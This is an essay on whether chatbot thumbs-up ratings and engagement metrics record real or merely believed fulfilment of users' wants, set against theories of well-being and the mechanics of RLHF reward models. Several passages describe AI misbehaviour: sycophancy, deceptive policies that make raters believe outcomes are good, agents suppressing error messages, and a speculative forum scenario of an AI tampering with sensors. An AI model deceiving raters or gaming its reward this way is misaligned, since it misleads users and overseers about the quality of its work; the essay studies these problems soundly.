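# User satisfaction ratings and the difference between getting what one wants and believing one has

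## What thumbs-up ratings, surveys and engagement figures record

User satisfaction ratings are scores that people give to a product or an answer, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply or a number from 1 to 5 in a pop-up survey. Companies that run chatbots use them to monitor a product, choose between versions of a model and train new ones. The practice relates to an old question in the philosophy of well-being, which is whether a person benefits from getting what she wants or from thinking that she has got it. The two often happen together, but one can happen without the other when she is wrong about how things turned out.

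Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check her tax form before she files it. The chatbot replies that the form is correct, so she feels relieved and presses the thumbs-up. However, she has entered the same deduction twice. She wanted a correct form and wrongly believes she has one.

She lacks what philosophers call desire fulfilment. On the standard account, which Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a desire is fulfilled if and only if what the person wants occurs, even if they don't know about it or feel anything. Believed fulfilment is the person's belief that the desire has been fulfilled, whether or not it has. Either can occur without the other, so there are four possibilities.

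| | She believes the form is correct | She does not believe the form is correct |
|---|---|---|
| **The form is correct** | Fulfilled and believed. She gives a thumbs-up. | Fulfilled but not believed. She distrusts a sound answer and may give a thumbs-down. |
| **The form has an error** | Believed but not fulfilled. She gives a thumbs-up. | Neither fulfilled nor believed. She spots the mistake and may give a thumbs-down. |

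The forms differ between the two cells on the left, but in both, the user sees the same sentence on the same screen and feels the same relief when she rates the answer. Nobody can therefore tell from her thumbs-up which cell she is in. The right-hand column has a smaller, opposite problem, since a suspicious user can mark down an answer that gave her exactly what she wanted.

This point applies to one user at one moment. Across many users, thumbs-ups could still correlate with correct forms if the chatbot is usually right or if people usually notice when it is wrong. The strength of that correlation depends partly on the detection rate, which is the share of failures that the rater notices before rating. The satisfied-but-failed rate is the share of interactions rated satisfactory in which the task failed. A hindsight rating, which the user gives after seeing how things turned out, could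 distinguish between the two cells on the left if the error comes to light.

Desire theorists usually count only the things a person wants for their own sake, as Heathwood notes, and few people want a correct tax form for its own sake. They want to pay what they owe and hear no more about it. If the tax office never spots the duplicate deduction, her wish to hear no more about it may come true even though the form is wrong. In the table, the correct form counts as what she wanted because she asked for it and because somebody could check it.

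### The kinds of signal

Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative-AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback, typically through a thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote. They also tested a feedback tool on 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Participants thought the thumbs were for rating whether a response was helpful or relevant. For problems they considered more serious, such as a harmful response, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report them. Some participants thought they were rating the content just generated, while others thought they were rating the whole feature.

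The researchers asked each participant to imagine a particular problem with the answer. Their test therefore shows how people report a fault they know about, whereas the woman with the tax form isn't aware of any.

Most of the time users press neither button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers about 36,000 turns of conversation over nine weeks in Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers. Users rated about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience in AI assistants, also found likes and dislikes extremely sparse in a random sample of 400,000 turns. It explains that rating does almost nothing to get the user's task done and brings her little immediate benefit. It describes such labels as sparse but reliable. That seems fair if it means that they reliably record what the user thought, but the tax form example casts doubt on whether they reliably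 record the quality of the answer.

For *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected satisfaction ratings of AI overviews, the generated summaries that some search engines place above their ordinary results. In a laboratory, 31 participants rated the overview on a five-point scale after every query, which yielded 554 records. A pop-up questionnaire under the overview on a commercial search engine yielded 6,589 more, from about 5,400 users. Following earlier work, the researchers treat search satisfaction as users' "perceived fulfillment of their information needs", so the ratings measure how far users believed their needs were met. That makes them suitable ground truth for predicting satisfaction, which is the researchers' aim, but not for judging whether the overviews were accurate.

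Companies also pay people to compare answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw a description of the character and the conversation so far, and ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. Some annotators held the conversation themselves, while others judged conversations that somebody else had held and from which they wanted nothing themselves. The rankings from this second group record a third party's impression of which reply is better, by the standard in the company's guidelines.

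A single annotator's choice is also hard to predict. In one of Meta's tests, three annotators judged each pair of replies separately, and the team trained a model on the pairs where all three agreed. Training left the model's accuracy at predicting a randomly picked annotator's choice at 59%, but raised its accuracy on unanimous pairs from 66.84% to 70.86%. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the single labels, and add that tasks demanding factual precision may need stricter agreement. But agreement only helps if the annotators check the replies, since three people who skim the tax form can all miss the duplicate deduction.

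### Engagement and the Bing experiment

An engagement metric is a count of behaviour, such as clicks, time spent or return visits, which a company uses as a sign that its product serves its users. It doesn't require users to give an opinion, so it covers the great majority who never rate anything. But it is hard to interpret. Meta, for instance, trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, reasoning that continuing indicates satisfactory content. A user might also continue because the reply missed the point and they are trying again.

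Wang and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in search. If someone clicks on an ordinary search result and spends more than 30 seconds on the page, search engineers traditionally count that in the page's favour. With an AI overview above the results, the long visit may mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it answered the question and made the reader curious about something else.

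Engagement and revenue can rise sharply when a product gets worse, as happened in a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Companies test changes by splitting users at random between the existing version of a product and a changed one, then comparing the two groups. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in one such test at Bing gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives tracked progress by its share of all search queries and by its revenue, so the broken version was a large success by those measures.

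The explanation is simple enough once someone looks for it. People who got bad results had to search again, and the advertisements looked more relevant next to them, so people clicked on more advertisements. Kohavi and colleagues break the monthly number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session here begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The random split fixes the number of users in each group, so the total number of queries depends on sessions per user and queries per session. A good search engine should raise sessions per user, since satisfied people come back, and lower queries per session, since people find what they want in fewer attempts. Fewer queries per session can also mean that people gave up. The total can therefore grow while the service gets worse. The researchers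 recommended sessions per user as the key figure to increase.

The Bing users evidently noticed that something was wrong, since they searched again, but the company's figures counted their retries as use. The woman with the tax form doesn't notice any problem. Measuring sessions per user would have helped Bing, because people who keep getting bad results eventually go elsewhere. It would be less likely to reveal her problem, because she may well return to the same chatbot next spring.

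### What else moves a rating

A rating is an imperfect record even of whether users believe they got what they wanted, because other things, such as the reply's tone, can influence it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so a reply may earn a thumbs-up for its agreeableness. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful.

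Nie and colleagues found that timing also affects ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, and often gave none when the chatbot asked a clarifying question early on, even if that question made the later answer possible. Models they trained to predict user reactions also relied too much on the sentiment of earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied considerably by use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so a high score could reflect the kind of conversation more than how well the model handled it.

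Expectations and mood plausibly affect ratings too. A user who expected to spend the evening on paperwork may give a high rating to a quick answer that an accountant would find thin, and the same answer may annoy her on a bad day.

Users also choose whether to rate an answer, and those who were delighted or infuriated by it probably have more reason to bother than those who found it adequate. If so, the average rating reflects extreme reactions better than ordinary ones. The user with the tax form might see a routine question and a plausible answer, and quite likely leave no rating.

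### How a rating becomes a training signal

Ratings matter more because companies use them to train models as well as to write reports. Since no one can rate every answer a model produces during training, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions as scores. The chatbot generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model learned from thumbs-ups given when users received their answers, its training data included the mistaken reply about the tax form as an example of success, with no label to distinguish it from the correct replies.

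Companies combine several signals. OpenAI says it weighs correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the signals the company uses to teach its models. Meta relied mainly on its annotators' comparisons. It used predicted thumbs-ups only to help pick training examples from sets of candidate replies, because it judged that a model could exploit them too easily. OpenAI also considers user data when deciding whether to release a model. It tests new versions on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

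### Experientialism and the awareness requirement

How much this matters to the user depends on what makes her life go well. According to the plain desire-fulfilment theory, she is better off whenever the form is correct, whether or not she knows it. Many people find this hard to accept, and the standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. He imagines meeting a sick stranger, strongly wanting him to be cured, and never seeing him again. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. It seems odd to say that the recovery has made Parfit's life go better.

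One repair is to say that a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if the person is aware that it is fulfilled. Heathwood calls this an awareness requirement. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, treats the issue as a question about an "epistemic requirement on well-being". With this requirement, only the case in the table's top-left cell benefits the user. The case in the bottom-left cell does not, because nobody can be aware that a form is correct when it is not.

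Experientialism, a stronger view than the awareness requirement, holds that two lives identical in experience are equal in well-being. Suppose one user has a correct tax form, another has the form with the duplicate deduction, and nothing ever comes of the mistake. If their lives feel the same, experientialism implies that neither is better off. The awareness requirement allows that the first is better off, because she has what she wanted and knows it. If the second user received a penalty notice, their experiences would differ, and an experientialist could count the distress as a loss.

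Writers on well-being call both views "the experience requirement", which can cause confusion because an argument for one may have no bearing on the other. On another view, subjective desire satisfaction, people benefit when they want something and believe they have it, whether or not the belief is true. Both cells on the left of the table count as benefits on this view, so it comes closest to what a thumbs-up records.

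## The argument that optimizing ratings adopts an experience-only theory of well-being

Neither a thumbs-up nor experientialism distinguishes a correct tax form from a faulty one whose error never comes to light. This suggests an argument that a company which trains its chatbot to earn thumbs-ups has taken a side in the philosophy of well-being, whether or not it meant to:

1. A rating depends only on what the rater has seen.
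2. So two outcomes that look the same to the rater get the same rating.
3. So an objective built from ratings is indifferent between real and apparent fulfilment, meaning that it scores them equally.
4. A theory of well-being with that indifference is experientialist.
5. So a developer who optimizes ratings adopts an experientialist theory of well-being.

The conclusion is a criticism of optimizing ratings if experientialism is false, as many philosophers think. They usually cite Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfectly convincing simulation of any life she likes. Many people judge that life in the machine would be worse than life outside it, and Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, rejects experientialism partly for this reason.

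The numbered steps are a reconstruction, and none of the writers discussed below combines them this way. Alignment researchers have argued for something close to steps 1 to 3, usually because they worry about deception. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* lists criticisms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turns ratings into a training signal. It quotes Steiner's remark that RLHF does whatever makes people press "approve", "even if that means deceiving you". These researchers don't claim steps 4 and 5, which draw a conclusion about well-being.

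Some writers have connected AI with the experience machine without discussing ratings. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* applies the thought experiment to chatbot companions such as Replika. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that a life in the machine counts as highly rewarding if human reward consists in pleasure, but not necessarily if pleasure is only a signal of reward. Ratings raise a similar question, since a developer can treat a thumbs-up as the benefit itself or as a sign of it.

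### What reaches the rater

Step 1 is incomplete because mood, expectations and the reply's tone also affect ratings. But the argument does not require the word "only" in that step. It requires the weaker claim that the state of the tax form can affect the rating only through its effect on the user before she presses the button. The timing matters because if she had shown the form to an accountant first, she would have learned about the duplicate deduction and rated the reply differently.

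Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build the same claim into a mathematical model of RLHF. Earlier theoretical work assumed that the person giving feedback sees everything relevant. They point out that chatbots consult web pages that users never see, and that users press the thumbs anyway. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems best given that belief. In the simplest case, training on her choices arrives at this score for an outcome *s*:

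score(*s*) = Σ B(*s′* | o(*s*)) × G(*s′*)

Here o(*s*) is what the rater saw, and the sum runs over every outcome *s′* that might have happened. B is the probability she assigns to *s′* after seeing o(*s*), and G is how good *s′* would be by her own standards.

Suppose a correct form is worth 1 to the tax user and a faulty one 0, and the chatbot's reply leaves her 95% sure that her form is correct. The score is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, whether or not the form is actually correct. The actual outcome affects the score only through what she sees of it, so two outcomes that look the same to her get the same score, which is step 2 of the argument.

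Real raters are less consistent than this. Because people disagree, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) suggests treating the reward for a given prompt and answer as a range of possible scores with different probabilities. Step 2 should therefore refer to average ratings. This barely weakens the argument, because the variation in ratings doesn't depend on whether the form is correct.

The phrase "look the same" is a bigger problem. The duplicate deduction is on the form in front of the user, and a more careful person would have spotted it. Two outcomes can therefore look the same to one rater and different to another, which matters once a company pools their ratings.

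### Pooled ratings are not wholly indifferent

A reward model learns from many people's ratings, and *RLHF Deciphered* describes the usual method as averaging their preferences. Suppose that correct answers always get a thumbs-up, which counts as 1. Wrong answers also get one unless the rater notices the error, in which case they get a thumbs-down, which counts as 0. If the detection rate is *d*, then:

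average rating of a correct answer = 1

average rating of a wrong answer = 1 − *d*

If a fifth of users notice duplicate deductions, the wrong answers average 0.8. An objective that tracked desire fulfilment would score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Correct answers still get higher pooled ratings, by a margin equal to the detection rate. A reward model that can read the form might even learn from the users who noticed, and give a low score to the reply that our user liked.

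Step 3 is therefore too strong. An objective built from ratings rewards real and apparent fulfilment equally only when no rater notices the failure. If some raters notice, it rewards real fulfilment more, though perhaps only slightly.

Developers might also correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues show that someone who knows exactly what raters believe when they see a given result can sometimes infer from their choices what they really value. In their examples, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads a log of what it did. In one example, a log that doesn't mention a package could mean that the agent installed it successfully or skipped it, but the rater's choices and beliefs together are enough to recover the value of each outcome. In another, the choices and beliefs are not enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had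 suppressed error messages.

The researchers then tried the correction with a simulated rater in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour. The correction found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They acknowledge that people's beliefs differ and that nobody forms beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. So the correction shows that step 3 has exceptions, but to use it, developers would need to know far more about their users' beliefs than they do now.

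Another exception, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, is a rater who knows exactly how the chatbot tends to behave and reasons perfectly. Her average score would equal the average real value of the chatbot's answers, even though she couldn't tell which ones were wrong. If the chatbot became less reliable, she would lower her scores to match, so it would gain nothing from looking better than it was.

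### From indifference to experientialism

Suppose that no rater notices a certain kind of failure, so the objective scores real and apparent fulfilment equally. Would a theory of well-being that also scores them equally have to be experientialist, as claimed in step 4?

Subjective desire satisfaction is a possible counterexample, because it also counts the user's mistaken belief as a benefit. It is close to experientialism, but if some wants never surface in consciousness, two people could have identical experiences and different wants. Subjective desire satisfaction could then count one of them as better off, while experientialism could not. So indifference between getting what one wants and only believing one has it conflicts with the plain desire-fulfilment theory and with the awareness requirement, but it doesn't settle which of the remaining theories a developer has adopted.

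A bigger problem for step 4 is that the tax user scores both replies at 0.95 only because she can't tell which form she has. In Lang and colleagues' formula, G can be the value of a correct form rather than the value of feeling relieved. If someone showed her both forms and pointed out the duplicate deduction, she would give the reply with the correct form a higher rating.

An experientialist could look at the same two forms, learn that the mistake will never have any consequences, and still hold that the user is equally well off with either. The user rates them equally because she doesn't know about the mistake, whereas the experientialist knows about it and thinks it makes no difference to the user's well-being. Giving a thumbs-up therefore doesn't make the user an experientialist, and if anyone adopts that theory here, it is the developer who chose to optimize her ratings.

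### A thermometer reading is not heat

The developer can reply that using a measure does not commit anyone to a theory of what it measures, just as people who use a thermometer don't think the reading is heat. A company can count thumbs-ups because they are easy to collect, while believing that the correctness of the tax forms is what matters. OpenAI, for instance, says that it weighs correctness as well as whether users like the answers.

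Researchers sometimes distinguish engagement from welfare. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses a model of viewers' choices to estimate how much extra engagement Netflix's recommendations produce. It says that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but makes no precise claim about welfare because the extra engagement could have several causes with different welfare implications. This is a reasonable way to use a measure, and it doesn't require assuming that viewers are better off whenever they watch more.

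The defence works for measurement but is weaker when a company optimizes the measure. Suppose a landlord pays a heating contractor according to the reading on a thermometer in the hall. The contractor can raise the reading by heating the building or by putting a lamp next to the thermometer. The landlord pays the same either way, and the lamp is cheaper. Even if he sincerely believes that warm rooms are what matters, whether the tenants are cold depends on what he pays the contractor for.

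This is a case of Goodhart's law, which people often state as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* applies it to chatbots, where the target is a learned reward model that correlates at best imperfectly with quality. If no rater can tell whether the chatbot checked the form or only claimed to, the difference doesn't affect the score, so ratings don't train the chatbot to check, even though the developer cares whether it does.

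Emmons, who worked with Lang on the mathematical model, puts the point similarly in the AXRP podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). He describes the outcome that a deceptive policy pursues as "just making the human believe the trajectory is good", where a trajectory is the sequence of things that happened. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a forum dialogue, imagines an extreme case in which an AI system trained to do what looks good kills the people who might interfere with it and tampers with the sensors so that those people appear to be alive. That scenario is speculative, but the tax example requires only an error that nobody catches.

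The reply to the thermometer defence shows that a developer's good intentions don't change what the ratings reward. The word "adopts" in step 5 suggests that the developer also holds a theory of well-being, which the reply doesn't show. A school board that pays teachers by their pupils' test results may understand that education is more than passing tests and still have chosen a bad way to pay teachers.

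A more defensible conclusion is that, where raters don't notice failures, a developer who optimizes ratings alone gives real fulfilment no more weight than someone who thought it didn't matter. A company that also scores correctness gives the chatbot some reason to check the form. The conclusion is also consistent with the neutrality of the Netflix study, which only measured viewing. A company that ranked titles by predicted viewing alone couldn't stay neutral, because it would have to put one title above another for each viewer.

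### The rival diagnosis

Critics who look for a theory of value behind these practices have usually found a preference theory rather than an experience-only one. On a preference theory, people are better off when they get what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach "preferentist" and say it assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should satisfy those preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) likewise says that developers who use RLHF have substituted preferences for values.

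Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, come closest to the numbered argument, although they write about recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show people. They observe that researchers describe these systems as estimating what users prefer and then recommending good items, and they interpret this as a claim about welfare that uses preference satisfaction as the standard. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare relate, and that it relies on economic theories that later research has contradicted. Their argument, like step 5, attributes a theory of welfare to people who haven't worked one out. But Khosrowi and Beck base it on how researchers justify their systems, which is better evidence of a theory than the choice of a training signal.

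Preference satisfaction and experientialism are very different theories. If the tax user prefers a correct form to a faulty one, a faulty form doesn't satisfy that preference, however relieved she feels. How can critics find one theory in RLHF when the numbered argument finds the other? The answer lies in how developers infer preferences from choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most common formula:

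P(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[U(*c*)])

The probability that a person chooses option *c* rises with its expected utility, E[U(*c*)], which is how good she expects it to be. β sets how reliably she picks the option she expects to be better. Her expectations depend on her beliefs, so a false belief can make her choose something that doesn't satisfy her preferences. A developer who infers her preferences from her choices alone assumes that her beliefs were accurate.

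Both diagnoses can therefore be right. Developers may hold that people benefit when their preferences are satisfied, yet optimize a signal that records whether people believe their preferences are satisfied. These developers already have a reason to want ratings that track whether preferences are actually satisfied, so a critic doesn't have to refute experientialism to persuade them.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) give some support to the developers' defence. They say the mechanisms behind preference-based training are "indifferent with respect to any particular value system". The same procedure could learn from people who had checked every form with an accountant. Any bias towards apparent fulfilment comes from who gives the ratings and what they know, and a company can change both without changing the algorithm.

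Laukkonen and colleagues also warn that preferences and well-being often diverge, because users might prefer flattery to truth or quick answers to real understanding. This problem differs from the tax case, in which the user wanted the right thing and didn't get it. A person who wants flattery and gets it has what she wanted, so any fault lies in wanting it.

### Where experientialists would object too

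Ratings don't fit experientialism well, and experientialists have several complaints about them. One is that a rating covers a single moment, whereas experientialism counts every experience in a life, including the distress of a penalty notice that arrives two years after the thumbs-up. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes a recommender criterion that covers some of this later distress by counting regret. The paper describes regret as the disutility people experience when the option they chose turns out worse than one they passed up.

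A user can also give a high rating while feeling bad. She might ask whether a lump needs medical attention, learn that it does, and give a thumbs-up because the answer was clear and useful, even though she feels much worse than she did a minute before. Hedonism, the most familiar experientialist theory, measures well-being by how pleasant a life is on balance, and her thumbs-up is weak evidence of that.

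Hired raters' scores fit experientialism even less well, because the raters are judging other people's conversations and have no wants or experiences of their own at stake. No standard theory of well-being implies that a user benefits because a stranger was impressed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, raises the question of how far a company can get by optimizing for data contractors' judgments when what matters is what users want.

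A company's guidelines for its raters are not necessarily a worse standard than users' approval. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. Guidelines that told annotators to check the arithmetic would protect the tax user better than her own thumbs-up does, but guidelines that ask which reply is more engaging, as Meta's did, would not.

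### Engagement and revealed preference

Engagement metrics fit a revealed-preference theory of welfare better than an experience-only one. Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what a person chooses, and on this theory people are better off when they get what their choices show they prefer. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a mathematical paper on recommender systems, refers to a table of "revealed preferences" inferred from watch time, views, likes and comments, and notes that the same interactions can also count as engagement. It then defines a platform whose payoff is the total of the numbers in that table.

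That total doesn't depend on how users feel. The Bing users who got bad results were presumably annoyed, and an experientialist would count that against the broken version, but their repeated searches raised Bing's figures. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites YouTube users who felt "sucked down a rabbit hole" and kept watching videos they considered mediocre. Their long sessions don't show that they enjoyed the experience or wanted to spend the evening that way.

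The revealed-preference reading also has well-known weaknesses. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that people may state or reveal preferences while they are uninformed, coerced or addicted, or after they have lowered their expectations. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), which asks whether AI systems could have well-being, distinguishes between being attracted to an action and merely being disposed to perform it, and this distinction applies to people too. A count of return visits shows that users are disposed to come back, but most desire theorists would want to know whether they are attracted to doing so.

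The table matches each signal with the theory it fits most closely. These matches are judgement calls, and a company can use a signal without believing the corresponding theory.

| Signal | Closest theory | Where the fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down when the answer arrives | Subjective desire satisfaction | Tone and mood affect the rating as well as belief |
| Survey score for satisfaction | Subjective desire satisfaction, or hedonism if the question is about feelings | It leaves out later experiences, which hedonism counts |
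| Hired rater's comparison | No theory of the user's well-being; it records whether an answer meets a third party's standard | The rater may not know what the user wanted |
| Engagement metric | Revealed preference | Failed attempts and compulsive use count as preferences |
| Hindsight rating | Desire fulfilment with an awareness requirement | The rater may still not know about a hidden failure |
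| Reward model's score | Whichever theory fits the ratings it learned from | It predicts a typical rater's verdict rather than this user's |

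## The case that ratings are good evidence of real fulfilment

A developer can accept that a rating records only the user's impression and still have good reason to collect it. On this view, ratings are useful but imperfect evidence of whether people got what they wanted.

OpenAI's stated aims fit this view. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about clicks and time spent than about whether users leave "having done what you came for". It had recently withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it says it is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". It also tracks whether people return, which could correct some mistaken ratings.

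Whether users do what they came for is a fact about the world, so this aim is close to desire fulfilment. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it would find out whether a user had succeeded, and the woman with the tax form would leave believing that she had.

One argument for trusting ratings is that users know more about what they want than they put in a request. Someone who types "quick dinner" may also want it to be cheap and free of the coriander her son hates. She can judge the recipe against all of these wants, while an outside checker sees only the request. Users can also see many outcomes immediately. A programmer who runs the chatbot's code and watches it crash knows that it failed. Users notice nearly all failures like this, so there is almost no gap between real and apparent fulfilment in these cases.

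### What users know that outside judges don't

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate a computer for someone else, offers some support for the claim about users' knowledge. An AI model played the user, with a full description of what that user needed, and rated the agent's work from 1 to 5. A separate AI judge rated the same work from outside the conversation, as did two human annotators, who each scored 990 outputs without seeing the original task. The humans agreed more with the outside judge than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings better separated successful outputs from failed ones.

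So outside judges can agree with each other and still miss something the user knows. But the simulated user had its needs written out in full, and real people are often vaguer about theirs.

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern of agreement among real users. It analysed a year of conversations with TWIZ-v2, an assistant from around 2023 that guided Alexa users through recipes and DIY jobs. TWIZ-v2 asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end, and users rated about 5,000 of 30,000 conversations.

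Users who completed a task gave an average rating of 4.17, compared with 3.05 from users who never started one. This gap fits the view that ratings reflect real fulfilment, although some people who finished were presumably still unhappy. The study recorded whether people reached the last step, but not whether their cake rose or their shelf stayed up. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that the link is only a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more willing to carry on.

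The researchers then picked 100 rated conversations, 20 at each score, and asked three annotators to rate the transcripts from the user's perspective. They grouped scores of 1 and 2 as negative and the rest as positive.

| | Correlation | Share of matching verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | 0.70 | 80% |
| Annotators with users | 0.24 | 61% |

Ferreira and colleagues attribute the difference to stricter annotators, who gave an average of 2.7 against the users' 3.4. But a sample with 20 conversations at each score has a user average of 3.0. The 3.4 appears to be the average for all the rated conversations, so on the same conversations the averages differ by only about 0.3. Stricter annotators could still have given a 2 (negative) where some users gave a 3 (positive), but strictness looks like a small part of the explanation.

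One reading is that users knew more than the annotators, who had only the transcript. A user knew what she had hoped to cook and whether the instructions made sense at the stove. The annotators may have agreed with each other because they all lacked this information. *JABER* (2026), on quality control when AI models help label data, makes the general point that judges can agree because a label is correct or because they share a bias.

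The other reading is that the users' ratings were noisy. People rate carelessly, or they are cross because the speaker misheard them, and no single feature of the conversations correlated strongly with the scores. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much noise this reading requires:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(annotators' reliability × users' reliability)

Reliability here means the correlation between two comparable ratings of the same conversation, which was 0.70 for the annotators. If annotators and users were judging exactly the same thing, so that the underlying correlation was 1, the users' reliability would have to be about 0.08 to produce the observed correlation of 0.24. Users who rated the same conversation twice would then give almost unrelated scores.

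That is hard to believe, even allowing for a small sample and an approximate formula. More likely, users were responding partly to things the annotators couldn't see. But those things may have been bad moods, for example, rather than knowledge of whether the recipe worked.

### Why averaging helps with some errors and not others

Even if individual ratings are noisy, a company with thousands of them can average the noise away. Suppose chatbot A gets 80% of tax forms right and chatbot B gets 75%. Every user can tell whether their form is right, but one in ten presses the wrong button by accident. A's share of thumbs-ups is 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74, and B's is 0.70. With 100 ratings each, B would come out ahead by luck about a quarter of the time, but with 10,000 each it almost never would.

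Suppose nobody presses the wrong button, but users notice all of chatbot A's mistakes and none of chatbot B's, perhaps because B explains its wrong answers more fluently. A gets 80% thumbs-ups and B gets 100%. Collecting more ratings would only make the company more confident that B is better, even though it is worse.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, deals with accidental errors but has no place for errors that everyone makes. It gives each answer a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as follows:

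P(A preferred to B) = exp(*s*(A)) / (exp(*s*(A)) + exp(*s*(B)))

Raters choose answer A half the time if the two answers' scores are equal, 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, and 95% of the time if it is three points ahead. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that the formula is based on the idea that raters see the answers but not their true scores, so they often get close calls wrong but seldom miss a large difference. The statistician then finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) points out that this usually involves treating all raters as identical and each comparison as an independent sample.

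Developers can train a reward model with the same formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −Σ log σ(*r*(chosen answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ converts a difference in scores into the Bradley–Terry probability. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the one raters chose, so training moves the scores towards agreement with the raters.

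Suppose all raters make the same error. The reply with the correct tax form deserves a score two points higher than the reply with the faulty one, but the faulty reply sounds more reassuring, and every rater counts this as worth three points. Raters then prefer the faulty reply 73% of the time, and the fitted model scores it one point higher. Even a million comparisons couldn't separate quality from reassurance, because they measure only the total of the two.

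Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model allow for better and worse raters. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. This helps with careless raters, but it still treats bad ratings as random. It could even backfire, because if one annotator checks the arithmetic and the others don't, her choices will look erratic beside theirs and the model may give her less weight.

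Developers know about some of the errors that raters share. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists a bias towards longer answers and says developers must correct for it explicitly, which they can do because length is easy to count. Nobody can correct in this way for a mistake that no rater has noticed. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that differences between raters' labels often have a pattern, and raises the possibility of another shared error, in which changes in raters' state while they work systematically distort their labels.

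### Hausman's conditions

Economists once made a similar assumption about people's choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman recounts in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022) that they treated mistaken choices as "mere noise" until researchers found that people err systematically. For example, whether employees join a retirement plan depends on whether joining is the default.

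Hausman thinks that economists can learn about welfare from preferences, although he denies that well-being consists in getting what one prefers, even when the preference is informed and rational. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, provided that people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Economists can then use preferences without first settling which theory of well-being is true.

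In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch breaks the evidential account into three conditions: people must have true beliefs about their options, be competent to judge what is good for them, and choose for their own benefit. He imagines a woman with a drink that contains arsenic. Her choice to drink it is poor evidence that it is good for her if she doesn't know about the arsenic, or if she knows and drinks it to prove to the authorities that the water supply is poisonous.

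Hausman and Hersch write about choices and public policy, but the conditions also apply to ratings with a small change. Users usually rate an answer after they receive it, so the beliefs that need to be true are their beliefs about what they received.

| Rating | True beliefs about the result? | Competent to judge it? | Judging her own benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user rates a joke | Yes | Yes | Yes |
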